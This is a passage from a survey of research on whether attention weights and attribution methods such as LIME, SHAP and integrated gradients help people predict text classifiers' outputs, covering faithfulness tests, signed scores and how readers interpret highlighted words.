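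Real models follow the formula only roughly, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of altered texts. The faster version of SLALOM uses random pairs of words from the review. The more accurate version deletes up to five words at a time, much like LIME.

The test most relevant to prediction used each method's scores to predict how the model's output would change when up to ten tokens were removed from a text. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the inputs. LIME, SHAP and the other additive methods did no better than layer-wise relevance propagation.

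SLALOM had no such lead when only the ranking of words mattered. Leemann and colleagues combined its two scores into one, then deleted words from film reviews, starting with the highest-ranked. On a measure where higher is better, SLALOM averaged 0.866 across three models, SHAP 0.868 and LIME 0.731. LIME's average was low mainly because it did badly on GPT-2. On BERT, it scored 0.875, against 0.901 for SLALOM. The second score therefore seems to help more with predicting how much the output will change than with finding the most important words.

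Leemann and colleagues tested how well each method identified the words that annotators had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews. For BERT, SLALOM's importances scored 0.807 and LIME scored 0.805, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores measure plausibility, or agreement with human judgments of relevance, but not whether the methods help people predict the model's output.

Leemann and colleagues used SLALOM's scores to change a classifier's output. SLALOM gave strongly negative values to neutral-looking words such as "anyway", "somehow" and "probably". The researchers made four small edits to a review, including adding some of these words, which changed the output from "positive" to "negative" but left the review's meaning essentially unchanged. The participants who edited hotel reviews with the help of a word list did something similar, but no one outside the research team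 tried it with SLALOM, and the researchers leave user tests to future work. Readers might struggle with SLALOM, because they would have to recalculate every weight to predict the size of a change.

### From one layer to many

In a deep transformer, earlier layers mix information between words before the last layer applies its attention weights. This cannot happen in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer model, which also leaves out residual connections and the non-linear steps between layers. Residual connections are linear and would be easy to add, but in a deeper model approximation errors could build up from layer to layer, and the assumptions behind the LIME formula may fail. The formulas are therefore exact or approximate results about a small model, and only a guide to what might happen in BERT.

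To test whether the relationship holds in a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers and six heads on IMDb reviews, reaching 82.2% accuracy. For one negative review, they compared LIME's scores with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. Words with more attention tended to have LIME scores of larger magnitude, often negative. This fits the one-layer analysis, but the comparison covers only one review and uses first-layer attention, while the human studies that used raw attention took it from the last layer.

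Research on larger models confirms that a token can receive a large attention weight but contribute little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys a common case, in which tokens such as the marker at the start of a text attract much of the attention but carry little information. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in one group of models that process images and text, such tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the layer's output.

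*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the relative length of the token's value vector and by how closely that vector's direction matches the layer's output. The resulting scores add up to 1 but can be negative. In the four-word review, they would be 1.5 for "questionable" and −0.5 for "popular". A negative score means the token opposes the layer's output, so the score does not always show which class the token supports.

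They tested four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by removing tokens' values in every layer and measuring how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Taking into account the length of the value vectors helped, and adding their direction helped further. These tests never removed the start marker and similar tokens, so raw attention did not come last merely because it ranked them highly.

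Attention weights can still be useful in deep models without the values. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) multiply each head's weights by a coefficient and add up the results. They learn the coefficients from the effects of 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, then use them on new texts. The scores predicted the effects of deletions about as well as a separate LIME-like model fitted to many deletions of each text. A plain average over heads did much worse for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. The method therefore combines attention weights with deletion-based attribution.

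## Attention weights checked against changes to the model and its input

In 2019, three papers began a dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Their experiments altered attention weights or the text itself and recorded the effect on the output. In recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, attention was a poor guide to what the output depended on. Later methods that weight or select attention heads, instead of averaging them, do much better. Some come close to perturbation methods such as SHAP, which alter the input many times. All of these experiments tested faithfulness, and none had people predict a model's output.

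### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions that attention should meet if it explains predictions. It should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do, and different weights should lead to a different output. Their main model was a BiLSTM with one attention layer. The BiLSTM produces a vector for each position in the text, and the model classifies the text using the sum of these vectors, weighted by attention. They trained it on seven classification datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and inference between sentences.

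To test the first condition, they compared attention with gradients and with the change in output when they removed one word at a time, ignoring the sign of both measures. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The averaging encoder is a simpler network that processes each word separately. Ranges cover the two predicted classes.

| Texts | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and word removal, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
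|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

A tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. Jain and Wallace concede that counting every pair, including pairs of words that hardly matter, adds noise to tau. But that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and word removal, which was usually much higher. A better explanation for the low tau, suggested by the averaging encoder, is that a BiLSTM mixes neighbouring words into the vector at each position, which the averaging encoder does not do.

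For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. In one film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave "positive" a probability of 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01. For this review, those weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and left the probability at 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and many texts in most datasets had alternatives near the maximum. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic, where a few words provide most of the evidence.

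The one-layer analysis shows how this can happen. If the output is a weighted average of signed values, and every position has a value between −4.8 and −4.5, the output stays in that range whatever the attention weights are. The probability of "positive" then stays between 0.008 and 0.011. According to Bibal and colleagues, *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) gives a similar reason why attention is unfaithful in LSTMs, where all tokens had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

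However, moving attention away from "waste" leaves the word in the review, and the vectors at other positions still contain information about it. The low correlation with word removal is therefore more relevant than the shuffling to someone who has to predict the output on an edited text.

### Removing weights from the largest down

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the output, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and left the rest of the network unchanged. Their classifiers assigned questions to one of ten topics or predicted review ratings on a five- or ten-point scale. Some had attention over words and others over sentences.

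Removing the largest attention weight almost always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the two changes were often nearly equal, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same predicted class after either removal.

Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights, largest first, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the number of texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order needed fewer.

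This gradient contains the information that attention lacks. In the one-layer model, it is the word's signed value. In the review "Questionable but popular film", attention ranks "questionable" and "popular" equally, but a gradient ranking for the negative class puts "questionable" first and "popular" last.

The results also depended on the encoder. In models without one, the predicted class changed after far fewer weights were removed, and ranking weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Ranking by the product of the two often worked better still. In models with a recurrent encoder and attention over words, the class often stayed the same until most of the weights had been removed, apparently because the encoder had spread the evidence across many positions. Serrano and Smith warn that the multi-head attention used in transformers could behave differently.

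### Training a rival model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that someone inserts afterwards do not come from a trained model. The search for alternative weights also had too much freedom, because the average IMDb review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights separately for each review while preserving a single output. Even if other weights would produce the same output, attention could still be one explanation among several.

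Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained rival models to reproduce the original model's outputs with different attention. A rival $a$ of the original model $b$ minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

With two classes, the first term is the absolute difference between the models' predicted probabilities. The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, rewards differences between the rival's attention weights and the original's.

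On IMDb, one rival model's probabilities differed from the original's by only 2.2 percentage points on average, while its attention differed by 0.62 out of a possible 0.69. It also classified as well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. With the same $\lambda$ on the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Jain and Wallace's main finding therefore still holds on some datasets despite the objection, although their separate search for each text exaggerated how easily attention can change.

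Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. The table shows F1 scores for predicting the true label.

| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
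| LSTM | All equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From the rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The rival model's weights were usually much worse, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives attention some meaning that a rival model cannot easily reproduce.

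This is good evidence that the original weights mark useful words, but not that they are more faithful. The simple network had to predict the true label, not the LSTM's output, and it was given the weights at test time. The LSTM had already processed the whole text before setting the weights, so they could leak the label. The rival's weights may also describe the rival as accurately as the original weights describe the original model. Still, the rivals show that attention maps can mislead people who are trying to predict a model's output. On IMDb, the two models give nearly the same probabilities, but a reader who compared their attention maps would expect them to behave quite differently.

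Equal weights lowered the LSTM's F1 by less than one point on two news datasets, so the dispute over attention matters little there. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from later tests because attention had almost no effect on the model's performance.

Failing to find a rival would not prove much either. *Staying True to Your Word* points out that a rival has to repeat the original's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. Rivals also seem harder to train on some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different attention for question answering or inference between sentences. This fits a 2019 result, described by Bibal and colleagues, that when a model classifies a single text, its attention works like a simple gate on each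 position, so the weights do not show the model's reasoning. Most human experiments comparing attention with LIME used single texts.

### When the post-hoc methods disagree too

Jain and Wallace treated disagreement with other measures as evidence against attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, using newer post-hoc methods and adding a transformer, DistilBERT. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers. The table gives the average tau on IMDb reviews. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP.

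| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.55 |

On the BiLSTM, the other methods agreed with each other more than with attention. On DistilBERT, almost all the methods disagreed with one another, so a low correlation between attention and LIME is as much evidence against LIME as against attention. Even the two approximations of SHAP hardly agreed. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients agreed moderately, but Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, so they could easily share errors.

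Neely and colleagues give two further reasons not to judge a method by its agreement with others. First, rankings can differ even when displays look alike. In one example sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average tau was 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. Second, there may be no single correct ranking, as when two words contradict each other and neither is obviously more important.

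They recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, which would measure plausibility. For example, if a classifier treats "Chicago" as a sign of deception, an explanation that shows this would not match intuition. It would score poorly on a test of intuition, even though it would help people predict the classifier's output.

### Learning how much to trust each head

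Attention has done poorly in transformers partly because of how researchers combined the heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the passage. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient for each head from the effects of deletions.

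Their main test resembles counterfactual simulation, except that a sum of scores, rather than a reader, predicts the model's behavior. They delete a random half of the tokens or sentences, add up the scores of those that remain, and use the total to predict how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. They repeat this with many different deletions and check whether higher totals go with higher probabilities. The learned combination beat both averaged attention and gradients, whether its coefficients came from the same task or from a general dataset. It also worked for tracing a model's answer back to its written reasoning.

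Learning the coefficients takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half as long as one run. The LIME-like models that performed similarly needed at least 32 runs for each answer, so the learned method uses less compute in total after roughly 2,000 answers.

The scores can show which of two deletions would matter more, but not whether either would change the answer, because they are not in units of probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use correlations both to learn the coefficients and to test the result, and a correlation stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten.

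### Attention inside Shapley values

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) weight attention by gradients instead. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero and average over all layers and heads. They then use the results to compute Shapley values, which are averages over all possible orders and the basis of SHAP.

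The best version uses only the CLS token's attention to each word. Each word adds the same amount whichever words are added before it, so its average contribution is that amount, and the Shapley step changes nothing except possibly the scale. The improvement over raw attention comes from the gradients. Two other versions use attention between pairs of words, which makes the Shapley step less trivial, but they did worse.

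The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better) for BERT classifiers.

| Scores | Short film reviews | IMDb | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.30 |
| Attention from CLS | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Attention from CLS, with gradients | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.16 |

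Attention combined with gradients roughly matched SHAP on short reviews. On IMDb, each method did better on one of the two measures, and on news, SHAP did slightly better. Combining attention with gradients takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model, while SHAP needs many forward passes.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to SHAP. Eggen and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so SHAP's top words could include some that counted against the predicted class. Removing those words raises the probability of that class and lowers comprehensiveness. The attention method largely avoids this problem because it discards negative gradients.

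Discarding negative gradients also hides which words push the output the other way. In the four-word review, the gradients for the output "negative" are 3 for "questionable" and −1 for "popular". The method sets the −1 to zero, which gives scores of 1.2 and 0. "Popular" then looks as irrelevant as "film", although deleting it would make the output more negative.

### Selecting eight heads out of 1,536

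In *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the task is to find the passage or image in a long document that supports a given answer. Tran and colleagues took 90 examples with known evidence, replaced the evidence with material from another document, and measured how far each head's attention to that position fell. They scored heads by this drop, lowered the scores of heads that spread their attention widely, and averaged the attention of only the eight highest-scoring heads. In their main model, Qwen3-VL, this excluded more than 99% of the heads.

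Another way to select heads, which takes less computation, is to keep those with the strongest attention to the evidence, without replacing anything. For text, the two methods were equally good, with F1 scores of 0.596 and 0.595. Selection by replacement did better for images, scoring 0.776 against 0.712, and where the answer needed both text and images, scoring 0.582 against 0.521.

TracLLM, a perturbation method, did better on text, with 0.712. It reached only 0.373 on images, which it was not designed to score. So even carefully selected attention did not beat perturbation on text, the only kind of evidence both methods can handle.

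The selection is causal only in the sense that it shows a head's attention responds to the content of the evidence. It doesn't show that the head affects the model's answer. The F1 scores likewise measure whether a method finds the supporting evidence, which the model may not have relied on.

### From predicting deletions to helping a reader

A score can predict the effects of deletions well and still not help a person predict the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test adds up the scores of all the text that remains after a deletion, which a program can do exactly but nobody can do by eye for a few hundred shaded words.

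Poor results in these tests are more informative than good ones. If readers can't tell from a method's exact scores which of two deletions would change the output more, they can't tell from highlights based on those scores either. They might still guess correctly, but from their knowledge of the language rather than from the highlights. This is a good argument against using plain averaged attention to predict the effect of an edit, especially when the words have no obvious meaning for the task, as in the hotel reviews.

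Attention's poor results in word-removal tests are a weaker argument against using it to teach people about a model. A researcher who had used word removal to choose between LIME and attention for Pruthi and colleagues' student models would have chosen LIME, but attention taught the students more.

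## What sign, scale and display add to an explanation

To predict how an edit will change a model's output, a reader needs to know which way each word pushes the output and how far. LIME's signed scores estimate both, but attention weights show neither. Tests with programs and with a language model suggest that direction and size both help prediction, provided they are accurate. There is less evidence from people. Colouring highlights by sign helped people spot fake hotel reviews, and LIME did no better than attention once Bhan removed its negative scores, but participants in both studies had to give the true label, not predict the model's output. Studies of display have mostly measured how important or helpful the highlighted words seem to people.

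### What a reader can infer from three scores

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Dull, not charming" as negative. LIME explains the probability of "positive" with an intercept of 0.50 and scores of −0.30 for "dull", +0.25 for "charming" and −0.15 for "not". These invented numbers add up to 0.30.

A reader who sees only the sizes (0.30, 0.25 and 0.15) learns that "dull" matters most and "not" least. The three words can have eight combinations of plus and minus signs. With an intercept of 0.50, four combinations give a total above one half and four below it, so the reader cannot tell the class from the sizes alone. If the reader knows that the output was "negative", four combinations remain, and deleting "dull" changes the class in only one of them.

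A reader who sees only the signs can tell that deleting "dull" or "not" should raise the probability and deleting "charming" should lower it, but not whether any of these edits would change the class. Counting signs can also mispredict the original output. If "charming" had a score of +0.50, there would still be two minuses and one plus, but the total would be 0.55 and the class would be positive.

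With signed sizes and the intercept, the reader can estimate the effect of every deletion.

| Deleted words | Predicted probability of "positive" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Negative |
| Dull | 0.60 | Positive |
| not | 0.45 | Negative |
| charming | 0.05 | Negative |
| Dull, not | 0.75 | Positive |

The intercept matters most in forward simulation. The three scores add up to −0.20, which gives 0.30 ("negative") with an intercept of 0.50 but 0.55 ("positive") with an intercept of 0.75. In counterfactual simulation, a reader who knows the original probability is 0.30 can start from there and ignore the intercept.

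All these predictions assume that the scores add. Deleting "dull" leaves "Not charming", which a competent classifier would label negative, although the remaining scores sum to 0.60. LIME's linear model doesn't capture the effect of "not" on "charming", so a reader using the exact scores would predict the wrong class. Someone who just read the two remaining words would probably predict the right one.

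Attention weights do not allow this arithmetic at all. Suppose the three words had weights of 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, leaving out punctuation and the CLS token. These are LIME's sizes divided by their total, 0.70. If every LIME score were a tenth as large, the same division would give the same weights, although deleting any one word would then change the probability by three percentage points at most. Because attention weights always sum to 1, they cannot show that no word matters much, as LIME's scores did for Hase and Bansal's review of "a bittersweet film". (Real attention weights seldom match LIME's sizes even after rescaling.)

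### How often the top-scored feature pushes the wrong way

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked whether explanations get the direction right. For each input, they found the feature $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and removed it. They then calculated how far the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ fell:

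$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the feature's score is positive, removing it should lower the probability, so $\Delta C$ should also be positive. If the two have opposite signs, the explanation fails, which Liu and colleagues call a violation. In the three-word review, "dull" has the largest score and counts towards "negative". Deleting it leaves "Not charming", which is plainly negative. If that raised the probability of "negative" from 0.70 to 0.80, LIME's explanation would fail.

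Attention weights are always positive, so the test treats the feature with the most attention as support for the output. A violation means that a reader who assumed the same would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods, not including LIME, on nine datasets and six tasks, from sentiment to questions about images. The simpler models had one attention layer on top of a recurrent or convolutional network, or were similar models for images. They tested the transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, only on questions about images. The table shows the percentage of violations, averaged over three ways of removing a feature.

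| Scores | Simpler attention models (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Input × gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not tested | 21.2 |

A sign is useful only if it is usually right. On the simpler models, the signed methods got the direction wrong far less often than attention did. On the transformers, attention was hardly better than random scores, and integrated gradients, a signed method, was only slightly better than attention.

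These transformer results may not hold for BERT classifying text. The test also counts tiny changes in probability the same as large ones. If removing one part of an image barely affects the answer, the explanation can pass or fail by chance, which would push every method towards 50%. Depth may also make directions harder to estimate. When Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their sentiment models, violations increased for almost every method.

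They also separated the gradient's sign from its size.

| Scores | Yelp reviews (%) | News topics (%) | Questions about images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Multiplying by the sign keeps the same feature at the top and changes only the direction shown, so the fall from 31% to 16% on Yelp reviews directly measures what the sign adds. Liu and colleagues emphasise this result, but the size of the gradient helped at least as much. Multiplying by the size moves a different feature to the top, one to which the output is more sensitive, and such features usually support the predicted class. Using both worked much better than using either alone.

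Common measures of faithfulness can miss errors about whether a word supports or opposes the output. Liu and colleagues found almost the same sufficiency scores for explanations that passed their test and those that failed it. A highlighted word therefore may not support the output even when the explanation has good sufficiency, as LIME and attention did in Pruthi and colleagues' study.

### Predicting BERT from the sum of the scores

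A signed explanation can also be tested as a whole by adding up its scores and comparing the sum with the model's output. *Explainability Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Bodria, Panisson and colleagues, 2020) placed an extra attention layer between BERT and its final classifier, and trained only that layer and the classifier on sentences from film reviews. It then gave each word's attention weight a plus or minus sign, depending on whether the classifier treated that word's vector as positive or negative.

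Bodria and colleagues used a program to add up the words' scores in each of 1,821 test sentences and predict "positive" if the total was positive. They measured agreement with the model by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random sentence the model labelled positive has a higher total than a random one it labelled negative. Integrated gradients scored 1.00, signed attention 0.97 and LIME 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. Raw attention weights could not have distinguished the sentences this way, because their total is always 1.

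This ranking partly reflects how the methods are built. Integrated gradients add up to the change in output from a baseline, so they should score near 1.00. The LIME totals left out the intercept, which can differ from sentence to sentence and can change the class, as in the three-word example.

The result for attention indicates how much the missing scale costs. In this model, the number that the classifier turns into a probability is

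$$\sum_t a_t\,(W \cdot h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight, $h_t$ is BERT's vector for word $t$ and $W$ holds the classifier's weights. Bodria and colleagues kept $a_t$ and the sign of $W \cdot h_t$ but dropped its size. With the size included, the total would have been the model's own score and the area would have been 1.00. Dropping it cost only 0.03, so signs combined with attention weights were nearly enough to recover the class of a whole sentence. This doesn't mean they would be enough to predict the effect of deleting one word, where errors in the other scores cannot cancel out.

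Since the program saw the explanation of each output it predicted, the test measures how much the scores reveal about the output, not what a person could learn from them. The signs also depended on the method. The three sets of scores usually correlated strongly, but negatively on some sentences. In the positive sentence "Not a bad journey at all", integrated gradients failed to capture how "bad" was used.

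### Directions and exact weights for GPT-4

Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use direction and scale on new questions. They replaced the language model in their benchmark with an artificial one whose workings they knew exactly. This model scores each of the five variable phrases in a question, multiplies each score by a weight for the phrase's position, and adds the results. A sigmoid function then turns the total into a probability of "yes".

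One question asks whether a doctor should treat a single child instead of a group of people.

| Phrase | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifty people | −0.02 | 1.05 | −0.02 |
| a car accident | −1.19 | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| acute respiratory distress syndrome | +1.48 | 1.20 | +1.78 |
| quite low | −2.35 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| minimal and reversible | −0.72 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The contributions add up to about 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76. The phrase "quite low", which describes the child's chance of survival, has the largest score but contributes little because its weight is small. A reader who saw only its score or only its weight would misjudge its effect, just as attention weights are misleading without the signed values.

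GPT-4 predicted the model's output with no explanation, a qualitative explanation or an exact one. The qualitative explanation listed the phrases at each end of the scale, showed which answer they made more likely, and ranked the five positions by influence. For each example question, it also listed the phrases that had raised or lowered the probability. The exact explanation gave the weights, the scores of all training phrases and the full calculation. Prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.54 with no explanation, 0.30 with the qualitative explanation and 0.16 with the exact one. Always guessing the model's average probability gave an error of 0.41, so GPT-4 beat a constant guess only when it had an explanation.

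The improvement from 0.30 to 0.16 cannot be attributed to scale alone, because the exact explanation also covered every training phrase, while the qualitative one named only the extremes for each position. Mills and colleagues also did not test sizes without directions. Still, GPT-4 clearly used accurate information about direction and size when that information was available.

Both explanations were true by construction and described the whole model. They are more like the list of word weights that helped people edit hotel reviews than like LIME's scores for a single text.

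Exact numbers also allowed GPT-4 to make a serious mistake. In one printed answer, it calculated a total of −1.24 but dropped the minus sign in the last step, and predicted 0.775 instead of 0.22. One phrase had no listed score, but any score within the listed range would put the correct answer between about 0.20 and 0.43. For the same question, GPT-4 predicted 0.15 with the qualitative explanation and 0.25 with none, so only the prediction made with exact weights was on the wrong side of 0.5. People adding up LIME's scores could make the same mistake.

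### How readers misjudge coloured words

Most displays show the scores as colours, and readers do not judge a word's importance by the strength of its colour alone. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowdworkers each saw 150 short English reviews with words shaded in red. They rated how important one word in each review had been "to the model" on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

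People rated darker words as more important, as intended, and this was by far the largest effect. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it look more important. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than nearly neutral ones, presumably because people partly rated how important the word was to them.

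In "Dull, not charming", the word "not" reverses the meaning of "charming", but readers might underrate it even if it were shaded correctly, because it is short and has little sentiment of its own.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again found effects of word length and sentence length. A word's position in the sentence had an effect in German but not in English. A third study, with 60 participants, used integrated gradients instead of random scores and again found an effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced that effect on Wikipedia sentences, with both random and SHAP scores. The evidence is therefore much stronger for word length than for position.

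Readers also compared the shades within a sentence. They rated a word lower at the same shade if more of the other words were darker, and some made the comparison explicit in their comments, for example by ranking a word third darkest. To the extent that people do this, colour hides the scale even when the scores have a unit. Scores of 0.30 and 0.03 could look equally important if each belonged to the darkest word in its text.

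In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried bars with a fixed width and a fixed maximum height, separate from the text. The bars removed the effect of word length but not the tendency to compare words with each other. Adjusting the colours to correct for predicted errors removed a drift in ratings during the study but introduced a different error related to word length.

### Displays that medical experts preferred

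Readers may not like the display they read most accurately. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomized trial. The experts saw the study type predicted by XLNet, a transformer, and the probability of that prediction. They read each abstract either plain or with the final layer's attention, averaged over heads, shown as background colour, text brightness or horizontal bars under the words.

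The experts rated bars the least helpful display for all four types of article in the results. On systematic reviews, bars averaged 1.75 out of 5 and background colour 2.58. Bars also caused more frustration, at 49 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text. However, the 1,000 ratings came from only five experts, so one or two with strong preferences could have produced these differences.

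Experts rated no attention display much above 3, but their ratings of the model's probability averaged more than 4 with every display. The probability states the prediction directly, in the units of the output, which may be why experts found it more useful for sorting articles. Carvallo and colleagues asked about helpfulness and did not test whether anyone could predict XLNet's output.

Schuff and colleagues found that bars can reduce a reading error, while experts in the other study disliked the bars they were shown. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different bars. Neither study establishes which display best helps people predict a model's output.

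Users' ratings would be a risky way to choose between explanations. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people worked with a question-answering system that was wrong half the time. They rated highlights from integrated gradients lowest for helpfulness and trust, yet performed best with them. The differences in performance between explanations were not significant, and distrust helped because the system was so unreliable. Across participants, though, higher trust and satisfaction went with worse performance.

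What an explanation highlights can matter as much as the colour or shape of the highlight, since naming an influential sentence helped a language model predict answers but naming a word did not.

### Scores that change from run to run

Errors in the scores can mislead even a reader who interprets the display correctly. LIME alters copies of a text at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different scores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of instability among the reasons researchers distrust post-hoc explanations.

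The problem should be small for very short texts. There are only seven ways to delete one or more words from "Dull, not charming", and 5,000 copies would include each many times. A review with 100 different words has too many possible deletions for any run to cover. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes about four times as many queries.

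Such errors matter most when a score is close to zero, where the sign can flip, or when a predicted probability is close to one half. In the three-word example, LIME predicts 0.45 if "not" is deleted, so an error of just over 0.05 would change the predicted class. It predicts 0.60 if "dull" is deleted, so the error would have to be more than 0.10. A fixed classifier normally gives the same attention weights each time it runs on the same input, but those weights can still be uninformative.

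Retraining the classifier can also change the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, which in text could be two words that nearly always occur together. If the features are equally useful, two equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. In simulations with two such features, their SHAP ranking flipped about half the time. What a reader learns about one model may therefore not apply to its replacement.

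### When scores can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods cannot reliably tell a user how a model behaves near an input. The user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, for example whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of recognising each behaviour in the worst case. For any rule that uses only the scores,

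$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The method must be complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline. Linear means that, if the model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
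- The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values further away.
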